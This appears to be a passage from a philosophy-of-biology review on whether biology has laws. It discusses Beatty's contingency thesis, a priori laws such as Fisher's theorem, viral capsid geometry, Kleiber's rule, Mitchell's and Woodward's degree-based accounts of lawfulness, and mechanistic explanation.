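Reutlinger (2014), in *Natural Law and Universality in the Philosophy of Biology*, separates this kind of dependence from the question of whether biological generalizations hold everywhere in space and time. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Michael Tooley about a garden in which all the fruit are apples. An orange carried into it turns into an elephant, and cherry trees there bear apples or nothing, but no other garden behaves this way, however similar. A law describing this garden would be truly local. Mendel's law is not local in this sense. If there are no cells with alleles on Mars, the law has nothing to apply to there, but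 that doesn't make it false. Reutlinger agrees with Beatty that biological generalizations are true only given special background conditions, but denies that this is peculiar to biology or that it stops the generalizations from explaining things.

This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks biology's subject matter confines it to the Earth. It doesn't rescue Mendel's law in its usual form, because the exceptions to that law live on Earth and have alleles.

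### Laws that need no observation

Sober counts Fisher's fundamental theorem as a law of evolution, and a simple case shows why he calls it a mathematical truth. Suppose that half the members of an asexual population leave an average of 1.2 offspring each, the other half leave 0.8, and offspring have the same fitness as their parents. The mean fitness is 1. Each half differs from the mean by 0.2, so the variance, which is the average squared difference from the mean, is 0.04. In the next generation the fitter type makes up 60% of the population, so the mean fitness is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04, an increase equal to the variance.

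This result follows from algebra, so we can check it without observing any organisms. If type i has frequency pᵢ and fitness wᵢ, and the mean fitness is m, then the type's frequency in the next generation is pᵢwᵢ/m. The new mean fitness is the sum of all the terms pᵢwᵢ²/m, and subtracting the old mean leaves the variance in fitness divided by m. For sexual populations, the formula uses the additive genetic variance instead, because offspring inherit only part of what makes their parents fit.

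Sober calls such a statement a process law, meaning that it describes how systems of a certain type develop over time, supports counterfactuals, and mentions no particular place, date or individual. Given a system's state at one time, a process law assigns probabilities to the system's possible later states, whatever the starting date. "Bachelors are unmarried" fails to be a process law because it doesn't describe how anything develops. Being a priori, or knowable without observation, doesn't disqualify it. In Sober's view, Fisher's theorem governs populations just as Newton's laws govern the paths of particles, and whether a statement is a law doesn't depend on how we come to know it.

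Part of Sober's disagreement with Beatty is therefore verbal, as he acknowledges. Beatty requires laws to be empirical and Sober does not. Both think that evolution has true mathematical models but no empirical laws, so they do not contradict each other when Sober says that evolution has laws and Beatty says that it has none. They do disagree about whether contingency is a good reason to deny that biology has empirical laws.

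Beatty also has a more specific answer about Fisher's theorem. In a note, he points out that it fails in some cases of abnormal meiosis, the process that forms gametes, and that population geneticists often derive it from the Hardy–Weinberg law. An allele that gets into most of the gametes of heterozygotes can spread even if it makes its carriers slightly less fit. Mean fitness then falls, but a variance is never negative, so the theorem never predicts a fall. Sober would say that the theorem is not about such populations. That is a fair reply, but we then have to observe whether the theorem applies to any actual population, and the answer depends on how segregation has evolved.

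Elgin (2002) argues that counting mathematical truths as laws is more than a preference about words, because a priori laws play the same role in biology as some physical laws do in physics. He concludes that laws need not be empirical. In later work, he and Sober defend a priori causal laws which state that fitter traits will probably increase in frequency. Marc Lange and Alexander Rosenberg object. Bradley (2017), in *A Priori Causal Laws*, sides with Elgin and Sober and adds that many other sciences have such laws. Díez and Lorenzano (2015), in *Are natural selection explanatory models a priori?*, examine Sober's claim that natural selection is unusual in having a priori models, and that classical mechanics has none in the same sense.

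If Bradley is right, a priori laws are less useful for the dispute about biology than they first seem, because they would not show anything special about how biology relates to physics. A theorem also differs from a law in the logical empiricists' sense. Fisher's theorem would be true in every possible world, so we can't learn from it which world we live in. A biologist who uses it to explain why a population became fitter also needs to know how much fitness varied in that population and that offspring inherited some of the variation, and these empirical facts are contingent.

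Sober finds it odd that attempts to state an evolutionary law precisely always seem to produce a mathematical model, whereas physical processes seem to obey empirical laws. Beatty and Rosenberg attribute this difference to how evolution works, but Sober suggests that biology's lack of empirical laws may have more to do with how biologists have chosen to build models.

### Strict laws and statistical laws

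Elgin has also defended the stronger claim that biology has strict empirical laws. His main examples come from allometry, the study of how the features of organisms change with body size. According to Kleiber's rule, the energy an animal uses at rest is proportional to its body mass to the power of three quarters, so an animal sixteen times as heavy as another should use only eight times as much energy. One well-known model derives the exponent from the geometry of the branching networks, such as blood vessels, that supply an animal's cells.

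Beatty could reply to that derivation that the rule is just geometry and physics. According to Li Shenghui (2024), Elgin answers that the derivation also needs bridge laws, which connect the biological facts to the physical ones, and that these are themselves laws of biology. Li objects that Elgin either argues too little for this or faces Beatty's thesis again. The objection seems right. One bridge law might be that large and small mammals all have capillaries of about the same width, but capillaries are products of evolution, and insects manage without them by carrying air to their tissues through tubes. The exponent isn't constant either. When researchers measure animals at maximum exertion, they get exponents between 0.80 and 0.97. Kleiber's rule is therefore a doubtful example of a strict law, whether or not it is biological.

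Creath proposes two statistical laws, rather than universal ones, that he thinks Darwin's theory cannot do without. The first is that whenever an organism reproduces, there is some chance that its offspring will vary in heritable features. If copying were always perfect, new species could not evolve. The second is that the chance of offspring having a major variation and still being able to reproduce is very much less than one. A major variation is one that affects the features biologists use to assign the organism to its species. Without this limit there would be no heredity and no lasting species.

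These laws seem to describe preconditions of evolution, whereas Beatty holds that every distinctively biological generalization describes one of its outcomes. But they are very weak. "Greater than zero" and "very much less than one" fit an enormous range of mutation rates, and the actual rates depend on evolved enzymes that copy and repair DNA. Beatty could add that no chemical process copies a long molecule perfectly forever, so variation is a matter of chemistry. Creath himself remarks that without the limit on major variation there would be no reproduction "in the usual sense", which suggests that this limit is partly true by definition.

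Creath also uses a broader idea of a law than Beatty. For him, laws are generalizations that imply non-accidental connections between particular events, and they don't have to be true. A law is biological if the things it connects are biological, whether or not chemistry ultimately explains the connection. On this view biology has many laws, such as that sunflowers follow the sun, or that a large tawny cat with an enormous mane is probably male and probably has a tuft on the end of its tail. Creath agrees that such regularities might have been absent if evolution had gone differently, but he thinks they are lawlike anyway, because the features may have a common cause and we rightly use one to predict another.

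He concludes that his disagreement with Beatty is more apparent than real. He accepts that evolution would probably turn out differently if it started again, and he argues that statistical laws help to explain why, since they allow for chance at every reproductive event. His argument shows that a contingent regularity need not be accidental, because it can depend on history and still have a cause that maintains it.

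### The shells of spherical viruses

In *Laws of biological design* (2010), the philosopher Gregory Morgan answers Beatty with a counterexample from the study of viruses. A virus carries its genes inside a capsid, a shell made of many copies of one or a few proteins. Morgan proposes as a law that the capsid of a spherical virus has 60T protein subunits, where T = h² + hk + k² and h and k are whole numbers. He argues that this law is distinctly biological even if the existence of spherical viruses is contingent.

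The number 60 comes from the icosahedron, a solid with twenty triangular faces and twelve corners. It looks the same after any of 60 rotations, including the one that leaves it where it is, so at most 60 identical proteins can sit on it in exactly equivalent positions. But most viruses have more than 60 proteins in their shells, according to Inference's *Mathematical Virology*. In 1962 Donald Caspar and Aaron Klug explained these larger shells with the idea of quasi-equivalence, in which the proteins sit in similar but not identical surroundings.

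A flat sheet of hexagons, each a group of six proteins, can close into a shell only if exactly twelve hexagons become pentagons, one at each corner of the icosahedron. The path from one pentagon to the next runs h steps in one direction across the sheet, then k more after a 60-degree turn. By the law of cosines, the squared distance between them is h² + hk + k², which is T. A face of the icosahedron therefore has T times the area of the smallest possible triangle, whose corners are the centres of three neighbouring groups. Each small triangle contains three proteins, so the twenty faces contain 20 × T × 3 = 60T proteins.

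| h, k | T | Groups of five | Groups of six | Subunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 60 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 12 | 20 | 180 |
| 2, 0 | 4 | 12 | 30 | 240 |
| 2, 1 | 7 | 12 | 60 | 420 |

The formula excludes many values of T, including 2, 5 and 6, so there should be no shells of this kind with 120, 300 or 360 subunits. Morgan's rule is therefore a much better candidate for a law than Bergmann's, because it is precise and a single shell could refute it.

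The papillomaviruses, which cause warts and most cervical cancers, do seem to refute it. Their shells have 72 groups of proteins in the positions that the theory predicts for T = 7, but all 72 are groups of five, including the 60 that should be groups of six. The shell therefore has 72 × 5 = 360 subunits instead of 420. Morgan states the rule in terms of the number of subunits, so it is hard to defend by saying that it correctly predicts where the groups are.

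Reidun Twarock and Antoni Luque (2019) generalized the geometry to account for the growing number of shells that don't fit Caspar and Klug's rule. Caspar and Klug's sheet consists only of hexagons, but other regular patterns, such as hexagons combined with triangles, can also cover a flat surface. Twarock and Luque use several such patterns, which makes the original theory a special case of theirs. Their scheme also covers shells that combine a major protein with smaller ones. It is more accurate than the original rule but excludes fewer designs.

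The step from the hexagonal sheet to 60T is pure geometry, and would hold for a paper model. Science News' *Armor-Plated Puzzle* lists other things with the same symmetry, including geodesic domes, cage-like carbon molecules and dice. Even water molecules can form icosahedral cages under special conditions. But geometry does not explain why proteins arrange themselves in this way. Asimov Press' *Why Are Viral Capsids Icosahedral?* gives several reasons. A virus needs fewer genes if it builds its shell from many copies of the same protein, a nearly spherical shell spreads stress evenly, and the arrangement is energetically favourable, so many capsids assemble spontaneously even in a test tube.

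Beatty can therefore divide Morgan's law into three claims. The claim that a quasi-equivalent shell has 60T subunits is mathematics. The claim that certain proteins assemble into such a shell is chemistry. The claim that spherical viruses have such proteins describes an outcome of evolution, and papillomaviruses are an exception to it. Morgan could best reply that biologists use all three claims together to explain a virus's structure, and that Waters was right to distinguish how widespread something is from what it regularly does. But this reply doesn't establish an empirical law that has no exceptions and belongs to biology alone. The example does show that sometimes only a few designs are available to evolution, which matters for how contingent its outcomes are, whether or not that restriction is a law.

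### A law for evolution without selection

In *Biology's First Law* (2010), Daniel McShea and Robert Brandon proposed the most ambitious candidate, the zero-force evolutionary law. Its general form states that diversity and complexity tend to increase in any evolutionary system with variation and heredity. This tendency is always present, but natural selection, other forces or constraints may oppose it or add to it. The law's special form states that diversity and complexity will increase on average in such a system if no selection, force or constraint acts on them.

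Diversity here means the amount of difference among organisms or species, and complexity means the amount of difference among the parts of one organism, or the number of kinds of part. An organism can therefore become more complex in this sense without working any better. McShea and Brandon compare the process to the aging of a new picket fence. The pickets start out alike, but one loses some paint, another cracks and a third rots at the base. After some years they are all different, even though nothing favored differences among them.

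Suppose that two parts of an organism start out the same length and that the length of each changes at random in every generation, independently of the other, with an average change of zero and a variance of σ². After n generations, the expected squared difference between their lengths is 2nσ², so the parts tend to become more different even though neither tends to get longer or shorter. If biologists find that two parts differ less than this, they have reason to suspect that selection or some constraint has kept them alike. The law thus gives them a baseline, much as the Hardy–Weinberg law does for allele frequencies.

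Leonore Fleming and McShea tested the idea in 2013 by comparing laboratory mutants of the fruit fly with normal flies. The mutants are protected from much of the selection they would face in the wild, so the law implies that they should be more complex on average. Fleming and McShea found that they were, and that the effect was larger in less constrained parts of the body. This supports the law, but laboratories tend to keep mutants that look strikingly different, which could exaggerate the effect.

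The obvious objection is that the law is just probability theory. Things that change randomly and independently tend to become different from one another, whether they are vertebrae, species or the pickets of a fence, and the fence example illustrates this because nothing about it is biological. Beatty would class the law as mathematics, along with the Hardy–Weinberg formula, which Brandon himself had already classed that way.

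A defender can reply that whether real organisms change independently enough for the mathematics to apply is an empirical question. Sometimes they do not. Two copies of a gene can stay alike because cells occasionally overwrite the sequence of one with that of the other. Differences also have an upper limit because DNA has only four letters. Two unrelated random sequences already match at about a quarter of their positions, and further random mutation will not make them any more different on average. McShea and Brandon can classify such cases as constraints, but if they do so whenever difference fails to increase, no observation could count against the law. To keep it empirical, they would need to specify the constraints in advance, which Beatty thought nobody could do for Mendel's law.

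## Lawfulness as a matter of degree

Philosophers looking for laws of biology usually start from a definition of a law and check each generalization against it. Mitchell calls this the normative strategy and blames it for much of the apparent failure to find any. The logical empiricists modelled natural necessity on logical necessity, which is all or nothing, because a conclusion either follows from its premises or doesn't. Mitchell had argued against Sober that no empirical generalization is necessary in that sense, so she considers the choice between law and accident badly posed. She asks instead how much a generalization depends on other things, and in what way.

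### Mitchell's pragmatic laws

One drawback of the normative strategy is that it lumps together generalizations that fall short of universality for different reasons. The lac operon is a group of genes that gut bacteria switch on to digest milk sugar. Biologists first promoted its mechanism as an explanation of gene regulation in all organisms, but later found other mechanisms in other organisms. Selection and drift, by contrast, often act on the same population at once. Deaven's distinction between how often a cause operates and how strong it is applies here too, but Mitchell complains that the strict definition treats both cases as just failures to find a law.

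Carrier followed what Mitchell calls the paradigmatic strategy, taking accepted laws of physics as his examples and arguing that biological generalizations resemble them. Mitchell objects that this does not explain what makes the examples laws. Raerinne (2013), in *Stability and lawlikeness*, adds that philosophers disagree about the examples themselves. Some regard the ideal gas law as a causal law, while others regard it as a summary of observations, as a definition or as false.

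Mitchell's own strategy is pragmatic. She asks what scientists use laws for, and answers that laws give them reliable expectations about what will happen. A generalization that does this job can count as a law even if it has exceptions, and it can do the job better or worse in several respects:

- **Stability** is how lasting and widespread the conditions are on which the generalization depends.
- **Strength** is how tightly those conditions determine the result. They may allow a single outcome or several, or only make one outcome more probable.
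- **Accuracy** matters in relation to a purpose. To kill insect pests, it may be enough to know roughly how a chemical affects them, but someone who wants bees to have more offspring may need a much more detailed account.
- **Simplicity** can make even a false theory useful, as when sailors navigate by Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts the Earth at the centre.
- **Manageability** is how easily people can work with a generalization. Before fast computers, scientists mostly had to use linear equations because they could solve them.

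Mitchell also considers the level of description, since some relations appear only between groups, such as predators and prey.

Unlike stability and strength, manageability depends partly on us. A faster computer can make an equation more manageable without changing anything in nature. A measure of usefulness can reasonably reflect that improvement, but it would be odd to say that the equation had become more of a law. The case for degrees of lawfulness therefore rests mainly on stability and strength.

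Mitchell agrees with Brandon that contingent regularities can explain things within a limited range. But she disagrees with keeping the strict standard for laws, because that standard favours a form of generalization that is rare even in physics, if it exists there at all.

### Relations that survive an intervention

Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, also relies on a property that comes in degrees, but he argues that Mitchell's stability is the wrong one for identifying which generalizations explain. For example, the association between hair and milk production in animals has lasted for many millions of years and holds on every continent. A biologist who found the hairs of an unknown species could confidently predict that its females nurse their young. But hair does not cause milk production. Mammals have both because they inherited both, and a nursing cat still produces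 milk if shaved.

Woodward uses the idea of an intervention to describe what is missing. An intervention on X with respect to Y changes X in such a way that any change in Y results only from the change in X. The intervention must not affect Y by another route or be correlated with other causes of Y. Shaving the cat is an intervention on its hair with respect to its milk, but giving it a hormone that affected both would not be. The definition does not refer to people or their purposes, so an intervention need not involve a human being.

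A relation is invariant if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on its variables. The relation between hair and milk is very stable but not invariant at all. In Raerinne's example from ecology, the maximum population density of plant-eating mammals is related to their body size under many different conditions. He nevertheless regards the relation as spurious, or at least as one that would break down under interventions on its variables.

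Woodward connects invariance with explanation because he thinks that to explain something is to show how it would have been different if other things had been different. His main example is the spread of alleles. Suppose that an allele a is harmful only to organisms with two copies of it, which have a fitness of 1 − s, while all others have a fitness of 1. Let q be the frequency of a, and p = 1 − q that of the alternative allele A. If organisms mate at random, it follows from Mendel's law that the frequency of a changes in one generation by

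Δq = −spq² / (1 − sq²).

If s is 0.2 and q is 0.5, the frequency falls by about 0.026. If q had been 0.1, it would have fallen by only about 0.002, because nine out of ten copies of a would be in organisms that also carry A, where they do no harm. We can therefore use the formula to work out what would have happened at other frequencies and fitnesses. These answers are right only if organisms still segregate their genes evenly when q or s changes. This is plausible for many populations, because making an allele rarer or more harmful does not by itself change how cells distribute it among gametes.

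Mendel's law needs no more invariance than this to explain what happens in such a population, although other populations have meiotic drive and selection could one day end even segregation in this one. Woodward thinks explanation depends on what would happen to the system we are explaining, not on what other systems would do. He uses this distinction to improve the counterfactual test for laws. If all the balls in an urn are red, then a ball drawn from it would be red, so even this accidental truth supports a counterfactual. It fails Woodward's test because putting a ball into the urn would not make it red.

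Invariance also comes in degrees. A spring pulls back with a force proportional to its extension, until it is stretched so far that it deforms or breaks. The rule still explains the force at moderate extensions, though only shallowly. A deeper explanation would use generalizations that hold under a wider range of interventions. Woodward's scale therefore has a threshold, since a relation must hold under some interventions to explain anything. Relations above that threshold differ in how deeply they explain.

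A regularity can have either stability or invariance without the other. Background radiation is at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero in every region of space, so this regularity is as widespread as possible. But heating the radiation in one region would not change the temperature of the others, because all regions get their temperature from conditions in the early universe. By contrast, a rule about a rare kind of spring, or about a neural circuit found in one species, may hold under many interventions.

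Woodward complains that Mitchell's account threatens to treat any regularity that happens to persist as a law, though perhaps a very weak one. The complaint is fair if laws are meant to explain, but the rule about hair and milk does very well if they are meant to give us reliable expectations. Mitchell needs something like invariance because she also wants pragmatic laws to explain events and guide interventions. But a biologist who has found a causal relation in one population still wants to know whether it will hold in the next. Woodward's later paper *Causation in biology* (2010) accordingly lists stability under changes in background conditions among the features that matter in causal relations.

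### What is common and what it does

Waters distinguishes how common a trait is from what things with that trait do, and this distinction shows why stability and invariance often differ in biology. The presence of an elastic layer in arteries may be very stable, but Woodward points out that we can use only the causal regularity to change anything, as when we pump fluid into a vessel with such a layer to make it expand.

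We cannot always tell from a sentence which kind of generalization it expresses. A physiologist explaining the circulation takes the elastic layer in arteries as given, so for her it is a fact about distribution. A biologist who studies embryos may instead explain the layer by citing a tendency of mammalian embryos to develop such arteries, which is a causal regularity. Waters concludes that we have to look at how biologists use a generalization before we can classify it.

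Waters applies the distinction to Rosenberg's discussion of Mendel's law. Rosenberg had described two ways of explaining the law, one through the machinery of the cell and the other through natural selection. Waters replies that these explain different things. The machinery explains why organisms with a certain internal make-up segregate their genes evenly, and selection explains why so many organisms have that make-up.

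Waters thinks that causal regularities have no exceptions, whereas Mitchell and Woodward think they hold to a greater or lesser degree. For Waters, an apparent exception shows only that biologists have not fully described the things the regularity applies to. Those things need not form a neat group. For example, only female fruit flies regularly exchange genetic material between paired chromosomes, although most flies of both sexes obey Mendel's law.

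This seems to make the regularities impossible to refute, because anyone can dismiss an exception as the wrong kind of thing. Waters admits this but thinks that repeatedly dismissing exceptions would make a regularity explain less. If laboratories kept finding elastic arteries that did not expand, we could say they were not the relevant kind, but the regularity would then no longer explain how blood circulates in most animals.

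He also admits that causal regularities are easy to come by. If a blade of grass has a single yellow dot, something in its make-up presumably caused the dot, and any blade with the same make-up would develop one in the same conditions. The importance of a regularity, however, is a matter of degree. It depends on how many cases the regularity covers, how well it fits with others in a larger explanation, and how well scientists understand what produces it. Very few fruit flies have the mutation that causes white eyes, but it helped geneticists explain complicated patterns of inheritance and locate genes on chromosomes.

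### Two kinds of stability

Raerinne's analysis of Beatty distinguishes two kinds of stability. A process has trajectory stability if it leads to the same result from different starting conditions, while a regularity has constancy if it stays the same when background conditions change. For example, warm-bloodedness evolved as an adaptation to a fluctuating climate. If the climate had been constant, there might be no warm-blooded animals, and so nothing for Bergmann's rule to describe. The process that gave rise to the rule therefore lacks trajectory stability, but the rule would still have constancy if it survived a change in conditions now that warm-blooded animals exist.

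The answer also depends on which property we measure. Edward Wilson and Daniel Simberloff removed the animals from small islands at different distances from the source of new colonists and watched as others arrived. The number of species on an island tended towards an equilibrium that depended on the island's size and distance from the source, but the same species did not reliably return. According to Raerinne, the number of species therefore had trajectory stability but the list of species did not, at least in the first years.

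Raerinne holds, with good reason, that the argument against biological laws should rest on constancy. How a regularity arose need not affect how reliable it is now. The genetic code may be partly an accident, but a mutation that changed it today would alter a large share of a cell's proteins and would probably kill the cell. Raerinne discusses this kind of effect as generative entrenchment, in which a feature becomes hard to change because so many others depend on it. A biologist can rely on an entrenched feature even if evolution would produce a different one next time. But Raerinne thinks many other biological regularities have only low or moderate constancy, so the argument still counts against them.

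### Kleiber's rule

Kleiber's rule, which Elgin presented as a strict law, is a better example of a generalization that is lawful to some degree. Because the exponent in the rule is 3/4, an animal 16 times as heavy as another should use 8 times the energy at rest, or half as much per kilogram. The main rival exponent is 2/3, which would be expected if animals produced heat in proportion to their surface area. With that exponent, the heavier animal would use only about 6.3 times as much energy.

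The difference between 8 and 6.3 is easy to miss when species of the same size also differ in energy use. It is clearer over a wider range of sizes. An elephant can weigh two million times as much as a tiny shrew, and it should use about 53,000 times as much energy if the exponent is 3/4, but only about 16,000 times as much if it is 2/3.

Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist derived the exponent of 3/4 in *A General Model for the Origin of Allometric Scaling Laws in Biology* (1997). They assumed that an animal supplies its cells through a branching network that reaches every part of the body, that the smallest branches are the same size in all animals, and that evolution has minimized the energy needed to move fluid through the network. Suppose that each blood vessel divides into two, and compare a small animal with a larger one whose network has three more levels of branching. The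 derivation then goes as follows:

1. The larger animal has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many capillaries. Each capillary delivers the same amount of blood, so the animal can use 8 times as much energy.
2. To minimize the energy lost in pumping, the branches of a vessel must together have the same cross-section as the vessel itself. The total cross-section is therefore the same at every level, and it is 8 times as large as in the smaller animal.
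3. For the network to fill the body, each vessel must be longer than its branches by a factor of the cube root of 2. Three more levels make the longest vessels twice as long, and the whole path from the heart to a capillary about twice as long.
4. The volume of blood is the total cross-section multiplied by the length of the path, so it is about 8 × 2 = 16 times as large. If blood makes up a fixed share of the body, the animal is 16 times as heavy.

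Kleiber's rule follows because 8 is 16^(3/4). The argument depends on how close evolution comes to the most efficient network, and biologists disagree about how often it reaches such an optimum.

Later measurements do not support a single exponent. Tom Kolokotrones and colleagues (2010), in *Curvature in metabolic scaling*, plotted the metabolic rates of mammals against their masses on logarithmic axes, where any fixed exponent would give a straight line. The points followed a curve that gets steeper as mass increases. This explains why earlier studies disagreed: a sample with more small mammals gives a lower exponent than a sample with more large ones. The result also conflicts with the original network model, which predicts a curve that gets less steep with mass, because in small animals friction matters more and the best way for vessels to branch is different.

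The same year, John DeLong and colleagues compared animals with much simpler organisms in *Shifts in metabolic scaling, production, and efficiency across major evolutionary transitions of life*. In bacteria and similar cells, metabolic rate increased faster than mass. In protists, which are mostly single cells with a nucleus, the two increased in proportion. Metabolic rate increased more slowly than mass only in animals. Brown, who helped develop the original model, also co-wrote this paper.

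Biologists have not agreed on a replacement, but one proposal is especially relevant to Beatty's thesis. In *Metabolic scaling is the product of life-history optimization* (2022), Craig White and colleagues argue that the exponent results from selection on metabolism, growth and reproduction together. They predict that human-caused environmental changes will lead animals to evolve lower exponents. If they are right, the exponent is a contingent outcome of evolution, however widespread it is now.

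Kleiber's rule does fairly well on Mitchell's scales, though better on some than on others:

| Scale | Kleiber's rule |
|---|---|
| Stability | Holds roughly for resting mammals in very different habitats, but not for bacteria or protists |
| Strength | Mass determines metabolic rate only loosely; sloths use about half the energy the rule predicts |
| Accuracy | Good enough to compare a mouse with a horse, but poor for predicting the rate of a particular species |
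| Simplicity | One exponent and one constant |
| Manageability | A straight line on logarithmic axes |

It is harder to say whether the rule is invariant. Fat uses little energy, so an animal's metabolic rate increases less when it gains fat than when it gains the same weight of muscle. There may therefore be no single answer to how changing an animal's mass affects its metabolic rate. If the network model were right, metabolic rate would depend on the number of capillaries, and it would be related to mass only because both depend on the size of the network. Raerinne similarly suspects that many scaling relations in biology are stable without being explanatory.

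### Whether "law" still means anything

One objection is that treating lawfulness as a matter of degree makes the word "law" much less informative. Even the statement that all the coins in someone's pocket are copper is stable for as long as the coins stay there. Mitchell does place such statements at one end of her continuum. But as Raerinne quotes her, she thinks it would be worse to reserve the word for the other end, because all the interesting variation in science would then fall into the single category of non-laws.

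This reply shows that we need the scales, but we could use them without calling everything on them a law. Woodward thinks that once we know under which interventions Mendel's law would hold, whether we call it a law makes no difference to how well it explains.

Marc Lange tries to keep a sharp distinction between laws and other generalizations. In *Ecological laws* (2005), he argues that the laws of a science must be stable as a group, meaning that they would all still be true under any supposition consistent with them and relevant to that science. For example, the law for the force on a moving electric charge might fail for a charge travelling faster than light, but other laws of physics rule out such a charge. Similarly, rules about the number of species on islands could be laws of ecology even though they would have failed if a meteorite had destroyed all life, because ecologists need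 not consider that possibility. Raerinne objects that the rules of ecology have exceptions even in the cases ecologists do consider. If one rule in the group can fail, it no longer excludes the situations in which the others would fail.

Raerinne prefers to define laws as generalizations that are highly stable, highly invariant and very wide in scope, where scope is the range of actual cases they cover. Biology may have few or no laws in this demanding sense. But each property is useful even without the others, so a generalization that falls short can still do much of what a law does. Invariance allows a generalization to explain, stability lets us extend the explanation to new conditions, and scope brings many cases together. Mendel's law is a law on Mitchell's definition but not on Raerinne's, and a plant breeder would have the same reasons to rely on it under either definition.

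## Explaining by mechanisms instead of laws

Geneticists explain why an organism segregates its genes evenly by describing how its chromosomes pair up and separate as it forms gametes. This explanation describes parts of a cell and what they do, and it doesn't have to cite a law. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) argued that satisfactory explanations in many sciences take this form. They based their account on molecular biology and neurobiology, and left open how far it applies elsewhere. Their search for the word "mechanism" in titles and abstracts in *Nature* and its sister journals from 1992 to 1997 returned 597 hits, yet they thought no philosopher had adequately analysed what a mechanism is.

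Machamer and colleagues define a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition (the set-up) to a finishing condition (the termination). Entities are things such as molecules and membranes, and activities are what these things do to bring about change, such as binding, bending or pushing. The entities must have the right locations, shapes and orientations, and the activities must have the right order, rate and duration. By "regular", Machamer and colleagues mean that the mechanism works in the same way under the same conditions, always or for the most part. Their definition therefore allows exceptions, unlike the strict definition of a law.

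### Why activities as well as entities

Machamer and colleagues think that describing a mechanism using only entities, their properties and the changes in those properties, as some philosophers would, leaves out how the changes come about. If we say only that a receptor was empty at one moment and occupied at the next, we have not said what happened in between. Adding that entities have capacities doesn't help, because we discover a capacity by finding out what a thing does. We know that aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches only because we know that it relieves them.

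Other philosophers instead try to reduce entities to processes. Machamer and colleagues reply that, as far as they know, every activity in these two sciences is the activity of some entity. They therefore keep both entities and activities, and note that an entity's properties limit what it can do, while an activity limits which entities can take part in it. Binding, for example, depends on the molecules having suitable shapes and charges.

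Machamer, Darden and Craver regard activities as types of causes. They follow Anscombe, who observed that the word "cause" is very general and becomes meaningful only when we replace it with a more specific verb, such as "scrape", "burn" or "knock over". On their view, pneumonia is cured by what penicillin does, rather than by penicillin as such.

Suppose a mechanism passes through three stages, A→B→C. The arrows stand for the activities by which each stage produces the next. A complete description includes every arrow, and Machamer and colleagues call this unbroken chain productive continuity. If we can't say which activity leads from B to C, the explanation has a gap, even if C has followed B in every observed case. Hempel could explain C by citing a law that C always follows B. For Machamer and colleagues, "It is not the regularities that explain but the activities that sustain the regularities,"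 so such a law would describe what needs explaining.

### How a signal crosses a synapse

Their main example is the synapse, the junction where one neuron (nerve cell) passes a signal to another. A neuron at rest is electrically polarized, with the fluid inside it about 70 millivolts negative relative to the fluid outside. Positively charged sodium ions are more concentrated outside. The membrane contains sodium channels, proteins that are closed at this stage. One part of each channel is a corkscrew-shaped stretch called an alpha helix, which carries evenly spaced positive charges. Another part is a hairpin bend with its own pattern of charges. This is the set-up, and transmission then proceeds as follows:

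1. An electrical signal spreads along the axon, the fibre that carries signals away from the body of the neuron, and makes the inside of the membrane less negative.
2. The growing positive charge repels the helix, which rotates and opens a pore through the membrane.
3. The protein bends, and this moves the hairpins into the pore. Their charges make the channel selective for sodium.
4. Sodium ions enter the cell by diffusion and electrical attraction. The voltage inside rises to a peak of roughly +50 millivolts, a change called depolarization.
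5. When depolarization reaches the end of the axon, calcium channels open there and calcium ions enter.
6. Vesicles, which are small sacs of neurotransmitter, join with the membrane and release their contents.
7. The neurotransmitter molecules diffuse across the gap, bind to receptors on the second neuron and depolarize it.

Machamer and colleagues describe the first four steps in detail, and textbook accounts add the calcium and the vesicles. The process ends when the second neuron depolarizes, because the signal is then electrical again and biologists treat what came before as a single process. Machamer and colleagues avoid calling the two ends "input" and "output" because most of the set-up, such as the shape of the channel, is already part of the mechanism rather than something that goes into it.

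Someone could go on to ask why like charges repel, but neurobiologists rarely do. Machamer and colleagues say that descriptions of mechanisms "bottom out" in activities that a field accepts as unproblematic. They find four kinds of these activities in the two sciences: mechanical ones such as turning and fitting together, electrochemical ones such as bonding, energetic ones such as diffusion, and electromagnetic ones such as the conduction of nerve impulses. The stopping point varies between fields and can change over time. Mechanisms are also nested. For example, the opening of a sodium channel is part of depolarization, which is part of transmission, which is part of most of what a brain does.

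### From a sketch to a schema

Biologists usually want to understand a type of mechanism, not a single instance in one cell. Machamer and colleagues use the term "mechanism schema" for an abstract description of such a type. One example is DNA→RNA→protein, James Watson's diagram of the "central dogma" of molecular biology. Cells copy a stretch of DNA into RNA and use the RNA to build a protein. A biologist can fill in this schema with a particular sequence of bases, the chemical units of DNA, and predict the order of the amino acids in the protein. A mechanism sketch, by contrast, has gaps that nobody can fill yet.

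A schema can be abstract without applying widely. In some RNA viruses the schema is RNA→protein, and in retroviruses it is RNA→DNA→RNA→protein. These are as abstract as Watson's but cover far fewer cases. Beatty would treat them as exceptions to a rule that evolution produced. Machamer and colleagues can agree, because they never required a schema to be universal, and each of the three schemas explains the cases it fits.

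In the early 1950s, biologists had only sketches of how cells make proteins. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that showed where the energy came from and where in the cell the amino acids joined together. But it didn't show what put the amino acids in the right order, without which a protein is useless. (Zamecnik later recalled that his group had known since 1944 that DNA must have some role, so the diagram may show less than they knew.) The molecular biologist Watson started from the nucleic acids, DNA and RNA. He adapted a proposal by the physicist George Gamow that amino acids fit into holes in DNA. In Watson's 1954 version, the holes were in RNA, and the bases around each hole gave it a shape that suited a particular amino acid.

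Watson's idea that amino acids fit into holes in RNA filled the gap with a known kind of activity, but it was wrong. In 1958 Andrei Belozersky and Alexander Spirin reported that DNA sequences differed greatly between species, while the RNA in ribosomes, which assemble proteins and contain most of a cell's RNA, was much the same. If that RNA hardly varied, its holes could not account for the different orders of amino acids in different proteins.

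Biologists still knew what the missing stage had to do, which narrowed the search. Francis Crick reasoned that the bases of nucleic acids are well suited to hydrogen bonding, a weak attraction that also holds the two strands of DNA together. He therefore proposed that a small RNA molecule carries each amino acid and finds its place by bonding to other bases. Transfer RNA does this by bonding to messenger RNA, which biologists identified later and which is a copy of the DNA sequence. The ribosome turned out to be an unspecialized site where the two meet. Zamecnik compared the two groups to teams building a railway from opposite ends, each aware of where they had to meet.

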